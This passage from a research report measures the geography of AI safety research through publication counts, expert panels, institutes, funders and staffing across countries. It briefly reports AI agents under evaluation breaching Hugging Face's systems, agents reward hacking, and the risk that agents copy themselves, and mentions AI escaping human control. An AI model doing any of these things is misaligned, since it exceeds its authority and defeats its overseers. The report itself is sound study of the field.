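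The estimates also give a rough count of the missing American articles. If the records had not changed, the American total would have risen from about 13,500 in the second release to about 14,600 in the third. ETO lists 11,829, about 19% fewer. The same calculation for China gives about 7,200, and ETO lists 6,772, only 6% fewer. The missing data therefore seem to affect American articles more, which exaggerates how fast China is catching up. But China would still be catching up if both shortfalls were corrected. The United States had 3.3 times as many articles as China in the first release and 2.5 times as many in the second, and it would have about twice as many in the third, instead of the 1.7 times in ETO's table.

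India's growth of 1,481% is the most striking figure in ETO's table, but much of it reflects a low starting point. An increase from 65 articles to 1,020 adds fewer articles than China's growth did. India probably published more safety articles in 2024 than Germany or the United Kingdom, although it ranks fifth for the whole period. This is less certain than China's rise, because if all of India's growth had come in 2020 and its output had then stayed level, it would have published only about 460 articles in 2024.

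Indian articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48.1 for American articles and 35.5 for Chinese ones, partly because Indian articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. But age can't explain why only 4.3% of them are highly cited, against 10% worldwide, because ETO compares each article with others from the same year. India also has few papers at the leading conferences. Stanford HAI credited it with 42 responsible AI papers in 2024, and it had fewer than 29 in 2025.

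The two largest producers, the United States and China, have similar shares of highly cited safety articles, at about 13.9% and 13.5%. The United States therefore has more highly cited articles mainly because it publishes more articles overall. Smaller producers have higher shares, with 19.4% for Australia and at least 17.7% for Singapore.

### The reversal in the AI Index

In ETO's data, China is gradually catching up with the United States, but in Stanford HAI's data it overtook the United States within a year. Between 2024 and 2025, Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers fell by half for the United States, from 788 to 394, and rose from 322 to 812 for China. The total rose by 19%, so the number of papers without a US-based author must have risen from 490 to 1,127.

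Stanford HAI calls the 2025 reversal in the responsible AI ranking "sharp" but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications and citations. China's lead in publications is a weak explanation for the change because it existed years earlier. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found Chinese authors on 25% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and American authors on 18%, when the United States was well ahead on safety.

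Emigration and hiring don't explain it either. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in a year, but fewer arrivals in one year would not halve the output of the researchers who were already there.

Another possible explanation is a change in method. The 2026 edition of the AI Index used the same conferences and keywords as the 2025 edition, but a language model took over most of the relevance checks. This could have changed which papers qualified, but it seems unlikely to have affected one country so much. If the United States had kept its 2024 share of papers, it would have had about 938 in 2025. To account for the shortfall, the model would have had to reject more than 500 American papers that people would have accepted, while still accepting Chinese ones.

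Stanford HAI revised its country counts for 2024. The 2025 edition gave the United States 669 papers and China 268, while the 2026 edition gives them 788 and 322, with the same total of 1,278 papers. Stanford HAI must have obtained better affiliation data or started to count papers differently. This revision alone doesn't explain the reversal, because it raised the American figure by 18% and the Chinese figure by 20%, leaving the United States with about two and a half times as many papers as China. If Stanford HAI processed the 2024 and 2025 papers differently, that could have contributed to the reversal, but neither edition describes how it assigns papers to countries, so readers can't check.

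It is also possible that the labels for the United States and China were swapped by mistake in the 2025 figures. The United States would then have 812 papers, up 3% from 2024, and China would have 394, up 22%, which would be unremarkable in a year when the total grew by 19%. There is no direct evidence of a swap, and growth in neighbouring places makes one less likely. Singapore's count rose from 39 papers to 112 and Hong Kong's from 46 to 98. Even if the 2026 edition also raised their 2024 figures by a fifth, both grew far faster than the total, which fits a real shift towards Asia.

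The published methods don't settle the matter. China's share has probably risen, since its output was already growing much faster than America's in ETO's data. The halving of American output is much less believable, and confirming it would require a list of the papers with the countries assigned to each. The United States still has the largest total for 2019 to 2025.

### China's share of safety research and of AI research

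China ranks high on AI safety research partly because it publishes so much AI research overall. Safety makes up a relatively small share of that output. The two can be compared using ETO's first safety release and its page on AI as a whole, which both cover 2017 to 2022 and have the same limits on language.

| Region | Share of AI articles | Share of safety articles | Relative share | Relative share, highly cited articles |
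|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| China | 25% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Europe | 17% | 19% | 1.1 | 0.8 |

China published about half as many safety articles as expected from its total AI output, and the United States more than twice as many. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles, so some 300,000 were Chinese and 216,000 American. Safety made up roughly 1.2% of the Chinese articles and 5.6% of the American ones.

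ETO found that Chinese researchers focused more than Americans on robotics and especially on computer vision, which lets machines interpret images. Americans had a slight lead in research on language and a larger one in safety. China's low relative share of safety research may therefore be due more to the kinds of AI its laboratories worked on than to their attitude to safety.

ETO's counts of both safety research and AI research omit Chinese-language articles, so the omission affects China's total more than safety's share of its AI research. If safety makes up the same proportion of the missing articles as of China's English-language articles, including them would leave that share at 1.2%.

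Suppose, for illustration, that another 300,000 Chinese AI articles from those years appeared only in Chinese. China would then have 600,000 AI articles and would need 15,000 on safety to reach ETO's worldwide rate of 2.5%. It has 3,600 in English, so 11,400 of the Chinese-language articles, or 3.8%, would have to be about safety. That is possible, but it is more than three times the rate for Chinese articles in English, and there is no obvious reason to expect it.

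The American lead in volume is now small enough that the articles missing from China's total could affect the ranking. In 2017 to 2022, the United States had more than three times as many safety articles as China, so even doubling the Chinese total would have left China behind. In 2019 to 2024, doubling it would give China about 13,500 articles, more than the 11,829 that ETO credits to the United States. Nobody knows whether that many articles are missing.

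China's relative share may also have risen since 2022, but the 812 papers in Stanford HAI's count aren't enough to show this. China had 53% of the responsible AI papers at the six conferences in 2025, so its relative share there would be above 1 only if it had less than 53% of all accepted papers. Stanford HAI's chapter on responsible AI doesn't include each country's share of all accepted papers.

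### Chinese research on frontier safety

ETO's definition is broad, so a country could have thousands of safety articles and still do little work on the dangers of the most advanced systems. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counts Chinese technical papers on this narrower subject, which it calls frontier AI safety.

Chinese researchers published few papers on frontier AI safety in early 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI's spring report, found an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months and named 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. That rate is about 180 a year, while ETO's corpus has an average of more than 1,100 Chinese safety articles a year for 2019 to 2024, so frontier safety was a small part of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research. The subjects of the frontier papers included making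 language models forget dangerous knowledge, the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models seek power.

China's AI safety output has grown quickly. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The latest figure is nearly four times the six-month average for early 2024. The trend is more reliable than the exact multiple, because the latest figure covers a single month and papers may cluster around conference deadlines.

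China's frontier safety research seems to have grown roughly as fast as the field as a whole, so its share has not necessarily increased. The conference tracker, which uses a similarly narrow definition of safety, counted 370 safety papers worldwide in 2024 and 744 in 2025. China's monthly count grew by a factor of about 2.4 between early 2024 and June 2025. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of count over slightly different periods. Concordia AI's counts cover only Chinese papers, so they can't show China's share directly.

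The topics of Chinese papers have also changed as AI systems have changed. *AI Safety in China #23*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, covered papers on safer AI models of proteins and on measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves. A later issue, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, covered papers on the security of agents and on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. American and British researchers study the same problems.

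Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Safety in China* report and an interactive website on 14 July 2026. The newsletter has since also covered work inside companies, including a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from reward hacking. Some of that work may never become a paper, so publication counts could miss a growing part of Chinese safety research, as they already do for American companies.

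## Regions with few papers, and what makes that a gap

Whether a region with few AI safety papers has a gap depends on the baseline. The relative share uses the region's output of AI papers. Those who think people should have a say in research on risks they all face would use population instead. A region's share of all science shows whether the shortage extends beyond AI. The number of AI users and exposure to harm are better for judging whether research happens where the problems are.

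### Africa's 2% against several baselines

Azmi and colleagues put African countries at about 2% of their 608 documents, or roughly 12. Africa has 54 of the 193 members of the United Nations and about 19% of the world's people. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) gives internet use as 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide, so Africa has about 10.5% of the world's internet users (19% × 37/67). Africa has 2% of the world's data centres and less than 1% of the supercomputers, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

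| Baseline | Africa's share | Papers expected out of 608 | Actual papers as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN member states | 28% | 170 | 7% |
| Population | 19% | 116 | 10% |
| Internet users | About 10.5% | 64 | 19% |
| Data centres | 2% | 12 | 100% |
| Supercomputers | Under 1% | Fewer than 6 | More than 200% |

Africa has between a fourteenth of the papers it should have and more than twice as many, depending on how one defines "should". The calculation is otherwise the same in every row.

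The last two rows are weak standards of fairness. They show that Africa's output is about what its equipment would suggest, which may help explain the shortage but doesn't remove it. A baseline that already reflects a region's disadvantages hides most of their effects. The relative share has the same problem. A continent that does almost no AI research could do as much safety work as its AI output predicts and still be almost absent from the field.

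Azmi and colleagues don't give Africa's share of all AI papers, so we can't tell from their 2% whether African researchers neglect safety. If Africa publishes 1% of AI papers, its share of safety papers is twice its share of AI papers. If it publishes 4%, its share of safety papers is only half as large. The comparison with all science has the same problem. A gap between Africa's share of papers and its share of people could come from conditions across its universities, in AI research or only in safety research, and each would need a different remedy.

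Comparing Africa's share of papers with its share of AI users gives a rougher measure of the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on the most capable AI systems, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate is probably below 10%. If 5% of Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people used these systems weekly, Africa would have 75 million users, or about 11% of the total. At 2% it would have 30 million, or about 4%. Even under the lower guess, Africa has half as many papers as its share of users would suggest.

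Exposure to harm is the hardest baseline to apply, because a faked audio clip and a lost job have no common unit and so can't be combined into a percentage. Segun and colleagues argue that Africa's risks may be more severe because its institutions have fewer resources to deal with them. They point to altered audio that spread during Kenya's 2022 election, outsourced office work that automation threatens, and discarded hardware, for which only 11 African countries have national rules.

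For the most extreme risks, though, exposure is easy to calculate. If an AI system escaped human control and everyone were equally exposed to the consequences, Africa's share of the exposure would equal its share of the population. People who worry most about catastrophe therefore have a particularly good reason to use the population baseline, under which Africa's shortfall is about 90%.

### How much a dozen papers can bear

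The figures for Africa and Latin America are based on very few papers, and the text gives them only as percentages, without a table or paper counts. Africa's "about 2%" of 608 papers could be anything from 10 to 15, and Latin America's "roughly 1%" could be anything from 4 to 9. Azmi and colleagues also don't name the countries or explain whether a paper by a Kenyan and a Nigerian counts once or twice.

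Finland is twentieth in their country table with seven papers, so no African or Latin American country can have more than seven. Brazil appears on their co-authorship map, which leaves out countries with fewer than three papers, so it probably accounts for at least half of the Latin American total. The Louisville computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has 25 papers, more than both regions combined. Latin America's count is so small that one productive doctoral student could raise it by half.

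These counts are too small to show that Africa does better than Latin America. The true counts might be 10 and nine. The two regions are also nearly equal relative to population. Latin America has only about 8% of the world's people, so its proportional share would be 49 papers. Its six papers are 12% of that share, and Africa's figure is 10%. We also can't tell whether either region is catching up, because a dozen papers over several years is only one or two a year.

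But the numbers are good enough to show that the shortfall against population is large. Azmi and colleagues' search found 4.7 British papers for every 100 in ETO's broader corpus, and only 0.7 Chinese ones. If African papers are as hard for this search to find as Chinese papers, and everyone else's are as easy to find as British ones, correcting for that would multiply Africa's 12 papers by about 6.4, to 77. That is still a third below the 116 expected from its population. Papers that Scopus doesn't index at all could narrow the gap further, but it would take dozens of them to close it.

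### India and Singapore

Azmi and colleagues call Southeast Asia's contribution "negligible", but their table lists 17 papers from Singapore. Ten papers in their corpus come from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. India has 27 papers, and together the two countries have more than twice as many as Africa and Latin America combined, so it makes little sense to describe Asia outside China, Japan and South Korea as uniformly absent.

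India and Singapore differ sharply when their paper counts are compared with their populations. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so its proportional share would be about 108 papers, and it has a quarter of that. Singapore has about six million people, or 0.07% of the world's population, so its proportional share would be less than half a paper, and it has about 38 times that share.

An average for Southeast Asia would hide the difference between Singapore and its neighbours. Singapore is among the twenty leading countries, but Indonesia, with more than 40 times as many people, is not. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Pakistan and Bangladesh are also absent. Azmi and colleagues work at universities in Malaysia, so their study is a Southeast Asian contribution to the subject, although it is about AI safety research rather than how to make an AI system safer.

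### The evidence from AI bias research

The best measurements of who is missing come from a neighbouring subject, AI bias. Shrestha and colleagues, most of whom work at a research centre in Nepal, studied 692 papers on AI bias, most of them published from 2015 onwards. Researchers in 52 countries contributed to the papers, and those in the United States led 337 of them (48.7%).

The Gini coefficient rises from 0.78 among those 52 countries to about 0.94 across all 193 UN members. Adding countries with no papers multiplies the difference between the coefficient and 1 by 52/193, reducing it from 0.216 to 0.058.

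The higher figure better describes participation across the world, but it counts every absent state equally. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as Ethiopia, if Ethiopia is also absent. Some of the 141 absent states are so small that nobody would expect them to have a paper on AI bias. The coefficient of 0.94 would be lower without the smallest states, but still well above 0.78.

India has more papers than any other country in the regions that Shrestha and colleagues regard as under-represented, which include Africa and Latin America. Indian institutions appear on 25 papers (3.6%). Indian researchers led 20 of those (80%), while British researchers led 59% of theirs. But Shrestha and colleagues found India substantially under-represented in collaborations. The most frequent partnerships in the corpus pair the United States with the United Kingdom (29 papers), Canada (17), Germany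 (14) and China (13).

Concentration also varies by topic. American researchers led 58.3% of papers on general methods for measuring and reducing bias, but 45.2% of those on health, the most international of the larger topics. The next largest shares of health papers also came from rich countries, with Canadian researchers leading 7.0% and British researchers 6.1%. Shrestha and colleagues cite a separate analysis of fairness in health AI, by Alberto and colleagues, which found that 82.2% of authors were in high-income countries.

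Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly in English and index research from richer countries, so they can't fully distinguish papers their search missed from research that was never done. They doubt that wider coverage would reverse the imbalance, which seems right given its size. They also found some papers by following citations from those they already had, which probably favours well-connected authors because uncited papers are hard to find that way. Their confidence interval for the Gini coefficient, 0.74 to 0.79, doesn't account for papers they missed, because they calculated it by resampling the papers they had found.

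How much of this applies to AI safety depends partly on whether the field includes research on bias. ETO includes it, while the conference tracker puts it in a separate class. A small group can study bias with a public model and knowledge of its own society. Shrestha and colleagues did this and found that language models show forms of bias in Nepal that tests developed elsewhere don't fully capture. Much research on the most advanced systems, however, needs computing power or access to a model's internal workings, so AI safety in the narrow sense is probably even more concentrated.

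The bias study probably exaggerates the American lead in technical safety research because it includes relatively little Chinese work. Chinese institutions appear on 8.7% of its papers, compared with 12% of ETO's safety articles and 53% of Stanford HAI's responsible AI papers for 2025. Their share of contributions is 1.5% in general bias research and 19.1% in research on language models. The study's finding that Africa and Latin America are nearly absent seems more likely to hold for safety research than its ranking of the leading countries.

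### Institutes, panels and expert reports

Researchers can also shape the field without writing papers, by testing models for a government or reviewing evidence for an international body. The main organizations that do this work differ greatly in how many people they draw from regions with few papers.

| Body | Total | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean | South and Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
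| Network of AI safety institutes, members in 2026 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writers by institution | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same report, senior advisers by institution | 24 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The same report, countries named as nominating advisers | 29 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| UN scientific panel on AI, members by nationality | 40 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in 2024, brings together government bodies that evaluate AI systems. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator after a meeting in San Diego.

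Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count eleven members of the network and place two of them, Kenya and Singapore, in the Global South. AISI, the British institute that belongs to the network, lists ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world per person, and if it is not counted as part of the Global South, Kenya is the only member from that group.

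Kenya was a member of the network but had no institute like the others. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, and that Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it in the network. Singapore plays a much larger technical part. Its institute wrote one of the network's recent publications, on how to test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it.

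The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 33 writers besides its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nine of them work at American universities, and none lists an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The 24 senior advisers come from a wider range of regions and include Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil and Alvaro Soto of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile.

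Governments and international organisations nominated a separate advisory panel, which covered a much wider range of countries. The 29 countries that the report names include Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore. The United States is not on that list, although it had many writers on the report. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers and chair decided what to include. African organisations such as the Equiano Institute and the African Centre for Technology Studies also reviewed the report, but nobody based in any of these regions helped to write it.

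Governments commissioned this series of reports after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, before the network existed, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the first edition as the network's own output. The distinction between the report and the network affects the count, because Brazil, Chile, India and Nigeria have all nominated advisers to the report without belonging to the network.

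A Chinese-led project divided the work in a similar way. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, produced by a group that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) led for the China-based World Internet Conference, is partly about fairer representation. Its contributors include people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and a Brazilian federal university, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself.

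### The UN panel, by nationality and by workplace

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closest to matching the world's population. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and no more than two members may share a nationality. The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 after the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

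Eight members of the panel (20%) have African nationalities, which almost exactly matches Africa's share of the world's population. But at least three of the eight work in Africa, and bibliometric studies count by workplace. According to the profiles in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, these three are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda. Four others work in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. The eighth, Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, runs a company whose location the profile doesn't give.

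Africa's share is 20% by nationality and between 8% and 10% by workplace. Only two members are American, but at least seven work for American universities or companies, including researchers from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Counting members by workplace would miss most of the diversity that the UN deliberately created, but counting them by nationality would overstate the expertise available to a university in Dakar or Cairo.

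The limit of two members per nationality disadvantages large countries. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people but can hold at most 5% of the seats, and it has one seat. South Asia has about a quarter of the world's people but only two members, one from India and one from Pakistan.

By late 2026 the panel was producing work on AI safety even in the narrow sense. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its first thematic brief, released on 21 September and summarised in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers from Uganda, Chile and the Philippines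 therefore have a formal part in assessing loss of control, a subject on which their countries publish little.

### The 118 absent states

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, found that 118 countries, or 61% of the UN's members, took part in none of seven international initiatives on AI governance. This finding is still cited as evidence of exclusion. The number partly reflects the choice of initiatives, since all seven were outside the UN and they included statements by the G7 and G20, which most countries can't join. It also measures diplomacy rather than research, because a country can sign a declaration without having any AI safety researchers, and researchers can publish whether or not their government has signed.

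The figure describes 2024, and governments have since created forums with wider membership. The UN dialogue is open to every member state. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes. Ten of them are African and 12 are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela also signed. African countries make up 34% of its founders, compared with 10% of the network of safety institutes. Neither percentage measures how much research those countries do, though the network's members are at least supposed to test AI systems.

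### Research groups in these regions

Africa has more organisations working on AI safety than a dozen papers would suggest. The white paper by Segun and colleagues has 25 authors from organisations including the Global Center on AI Governance and Research ICT Africa in South Africa and the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

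Most of the corpora would miss this paper, because Scopus mainly covers journals, books and conference proceedings, and ETO excludes research agendas by definition. A count that included it would also credit several countries outside Africa, because some authors work in Oxford, Cambridge and Luxembourg. One of them is Tegawendé Bissyandé, a member of the UN panel from Burkina Faso. The paper lists only his affiliation with the University of Luxembourg, although he also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso.

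Other African groups focus on building AI for local use. Marivate directs an institute at the University of Pretoria and helped found Masakhane, which works on African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers. Work like this trains people and produces data that safety research could use, but much of it isn't safety research under any definition in use.

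Latin American groups have scrutinised systems that governments already use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined a system that was said to predict teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta. The researchers rebuilt the method from published information and found contaminated training data and a biased database. Two Argentine organisations, ODIA and CELS, went to court over facial recognition in Buenos Aires. The law restricted the system to searches for people on a list of fugitives, but court-ordered technical examinations showed that it had run searches on more than 15,000 others. In Chile, GobLab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez has assessed bias and transparency in more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021.

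In three academic audits, Indian researchers adapted an American study of facial analysis to test how well commercial products work for Indian users. Two audits covered face recognition and related services, and one covered speech recognition. In all three, the products performed much worse on Indian faces or voices than on Western benchmarks. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras has a Centre for Responsible AI, whose head, Balaraman Ravindran, sits on the UN panel. In Southeast Asia, AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, an open-source language model for the region.

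Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no fully published independent audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. For comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

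The total is approximate. GobLab has assessed more than a dozen models, and Eticas, which produced the paper, has carried out 13 assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Counting each assessed system would take the total above twenty, so the paper must count whole programmes as single cases or leave some out. Eticas also has an interest in the result, because it performs audits and recommends that funders require them. But even a total of 40 would be very small compared with the number of systems in use.

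Much of this work concerns fairness, public services and accountability. The phrase search and the conference tracker would probably miss most of it, so these regions seem to produce less AI safety research when the definition is narrower. In 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy and environmental effects, which are prominent in the African agenda.

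### What 26.8% of African states did

The most quoted figure on African capacity is that 26.8% of the states measured showed concrete activity on AI safety. Segun and colleagues took it from the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, led by researchers in South Africa. According to *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, from the Canadian development agency IDRC, 160 researchers collected data for 138 countries and jurisdictions. They assessed 41 African countries and found evidence of work on "safety, accuracy and reliability" in 11, or 26.8%.

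Thirteen of Africa's 54 UN members weren't in the index. The share for the whole continent would be 20% if none of them had any activity and 44% if all of them did. The lower end is more plausible, since countries with active AI policies are probably easier to include.

The threshold for activity was low. A country qualified if the researchers found a government framework, a government action or an initiative from outside government. Kenya was the only African country with all three, and its framework was a digital plan that called for a future national AI strategy to make systems safe. Morocco's human rights council had published a report that discussed safety, and Ghana was still drafting a policy. The 26.8% therefore doesn't measure the share of African countries that conduct AI safety research. Some of the 11 may conduct none, and researchers in the other 30 may have published papers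 that the index wasn't designed to find.

The figure is also out of date. The 2026 edition covers 135 countries and ranks Nigeria first in Africa and 38th in the world, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress but Calls for Stronger*. Nigeria rose 42 places between editions. 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* lists trust and safety as one of five pillars in the new assessment. The first edition had 19 areas and three kinds of evidence, so part of Nigeria's rise may come from the change in method. But Nigeria did adopt a national AI strategy in 2025, and by July of that year 12 other African countries had strategies or draft policies, according to Okolo and Raji.

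## Institutions, funders and the reasons research gathers in a few places

AI safety research is far less concentrated among institutions than among countries. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most safety articles of any institution in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, but its 646 articles are only about 1% of the total. The ten leading institutions together account for at most 8% of the articles, while the United States alone accounts for 21%.

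| Institution | Safety articles | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 25% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 | 19% |
| Stanford University | 445 | 93 | 21% |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 21% |
| Google | 363 | 119 | 33% |
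| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | Outside the top ten | |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | Outside the top ten | |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 | 26% |

Tsinghua overtakes Carnegie Mellon when only highly cited articles are counted, and Google rises from seventh to third. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (75 articles) and the University of Washington (73) replace Georgia Tech and Munich in the top ten. The top ten institutions have up to 18% of the highly cited articles, so these articles are roughly twice as concentrated as the field as a whole. Tsinghua's lead depends on where ETO sets the threshold for "highly cited", though. Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles average 366 citations each, and Tsinghua's average 163.

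Companies publish a small share of AI safety articles. The ten that publish the most account for at most 3% of ETO's corpus, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them.

### Safety organisations and their funders

The conference tracker's builders searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then credited each linked paper to the organisation that seemed to have led it. MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When the builders counted every affiliation instead, companies came out ahead, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

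The rules for choosing a lead organisation favoured MATS and Mila. A company was credited with a paper only if its staff led it. MATS was credited even when the authors mentioned the programme only in their acknowledgements, and Mila was sometimes credited when one of its members was just a co-author or mentor. The small differences between the three leaders therefore mean very little.

Philanthropic funding is much more concentrated. Authors credit Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, in 120 papers, and the next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

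But those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, and most safety papers have no visible connection to this network. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 (16%) did. Papers without a link rose from four to 804, accounting for 85% of the growth between those years. The tracker's builders say that the network's share is "slightly shrinking", which seems too mild. They found links for about 600 papers overall, so the average share before 2026 must have been about a third, twice the 2026 figure. They estimate that they missed around 10% of the links to organisations, far too few to change these findings.

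Much of this growth outside the network could still come from the same countries, and even the same campuses, as the work inside it. For example, a paper from a Stanford laboratory with a government grant counts as outside the network.

### Counting staff

Headcounts include work that never becomes a conference paper. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked in AI safety, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 FTEs did technical research and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

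McAleese used Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 629 FTEs, of whom 604 are at organisations that were still active in 2025. (The table gives a total of 645, but its rows add up to 629.)

The total is probably too low, because the method mostly finds organisations that call their work AI safety. In a comment on the estimate, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's 10, and added that many academics work on safety without using the label. McAleese agreed that the figure measures staff at safety organisations. The estimate also overcounts in places. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter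 of the centre's 25 listed FTEs worked on relevant subjects.

The conference papers also suggest an undercount. The 804 papers from 2026 without a link come from only two conferences. If each took one person six months, they represent about 400 FTEs, most of whom are probably missing from McAleese's list.

Chinese researchers are especially scarce in the technical list. It includes one group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, and nobody from Tsinghua, which is second in ETO's table. Concordia AI named 11 Chinese groups in 2024, counting only work on frontier safety. The headcount is therefore a poor guide to how the United States compares with China, though it is useful for locating English-speaking safety organisations.

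### The San Francisco Bay Area and London

McAleese gives no locations, but the headquarters of the larger organisations are well known. Assigning all staff to their organisation's headquarters gives a rough geographic distribution of the 604 active technical FTEs.

| Location | FTEs | Share | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 255 | 42% | Anthropic (40), METR (31), Goodfire (29), MATS (20), Stanford Center for AI Safety (20), Constellation (18), FAR (15), OpenAI (15), Transluce (15), Center for Human-Compatible AI (10), Redwood Research (10) and six smaller groups (32) |
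| London | 119 | 20% | AI Security Institute (50), Google DeepMind (30), Apollo Research (19), Conjecture (10), London Initiative for AI Safety (10) |
| Elsewhere or unclear | 230 | 38% | Apart Research (30), David Krueger's group (15), David Bau's group (12) and others |

About 60% of the technical staff that McAleese found are in these two areas. The split between them is less certain, because MATS has offices in both and several companies employ safety researchers in both. Governments attract some non-technical staff. The largest employer on the non-technical list is the European AI Office in Brussels, with 50 full-time-equivalent staff.

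The Bay Area looks far less important under ETO's much broader definition. Stanford, Berkeley and Google are the only Bay Area institutions in ETO's top ten, and together they have at most 2% of its articles. So there are two patterns to explain: dedicated safety organisations cluster in two metropolitan areas, while the wider research on robustness, explainability and bias is spread across a large number of universities, mostly in a few countries.

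### Where AI researchers already work

The distribution of AI safety research across countries mostly follows the number of people in each country who work on AI of any kind. Stanford HAI publishes the company Zeki Data's counts of people who have visibly contributed to AI, for example through research, data or models. The counts exclude China.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Safety articles per 1,000 of them |
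|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 54 |
| India | 50,460 | 46 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 72 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 47 |
| France | 18,820 | 62 |
| Australia | 14,540 | 82 |
| Italy | 13,230 | 79 |
| Japan | 6,280 | 148 |

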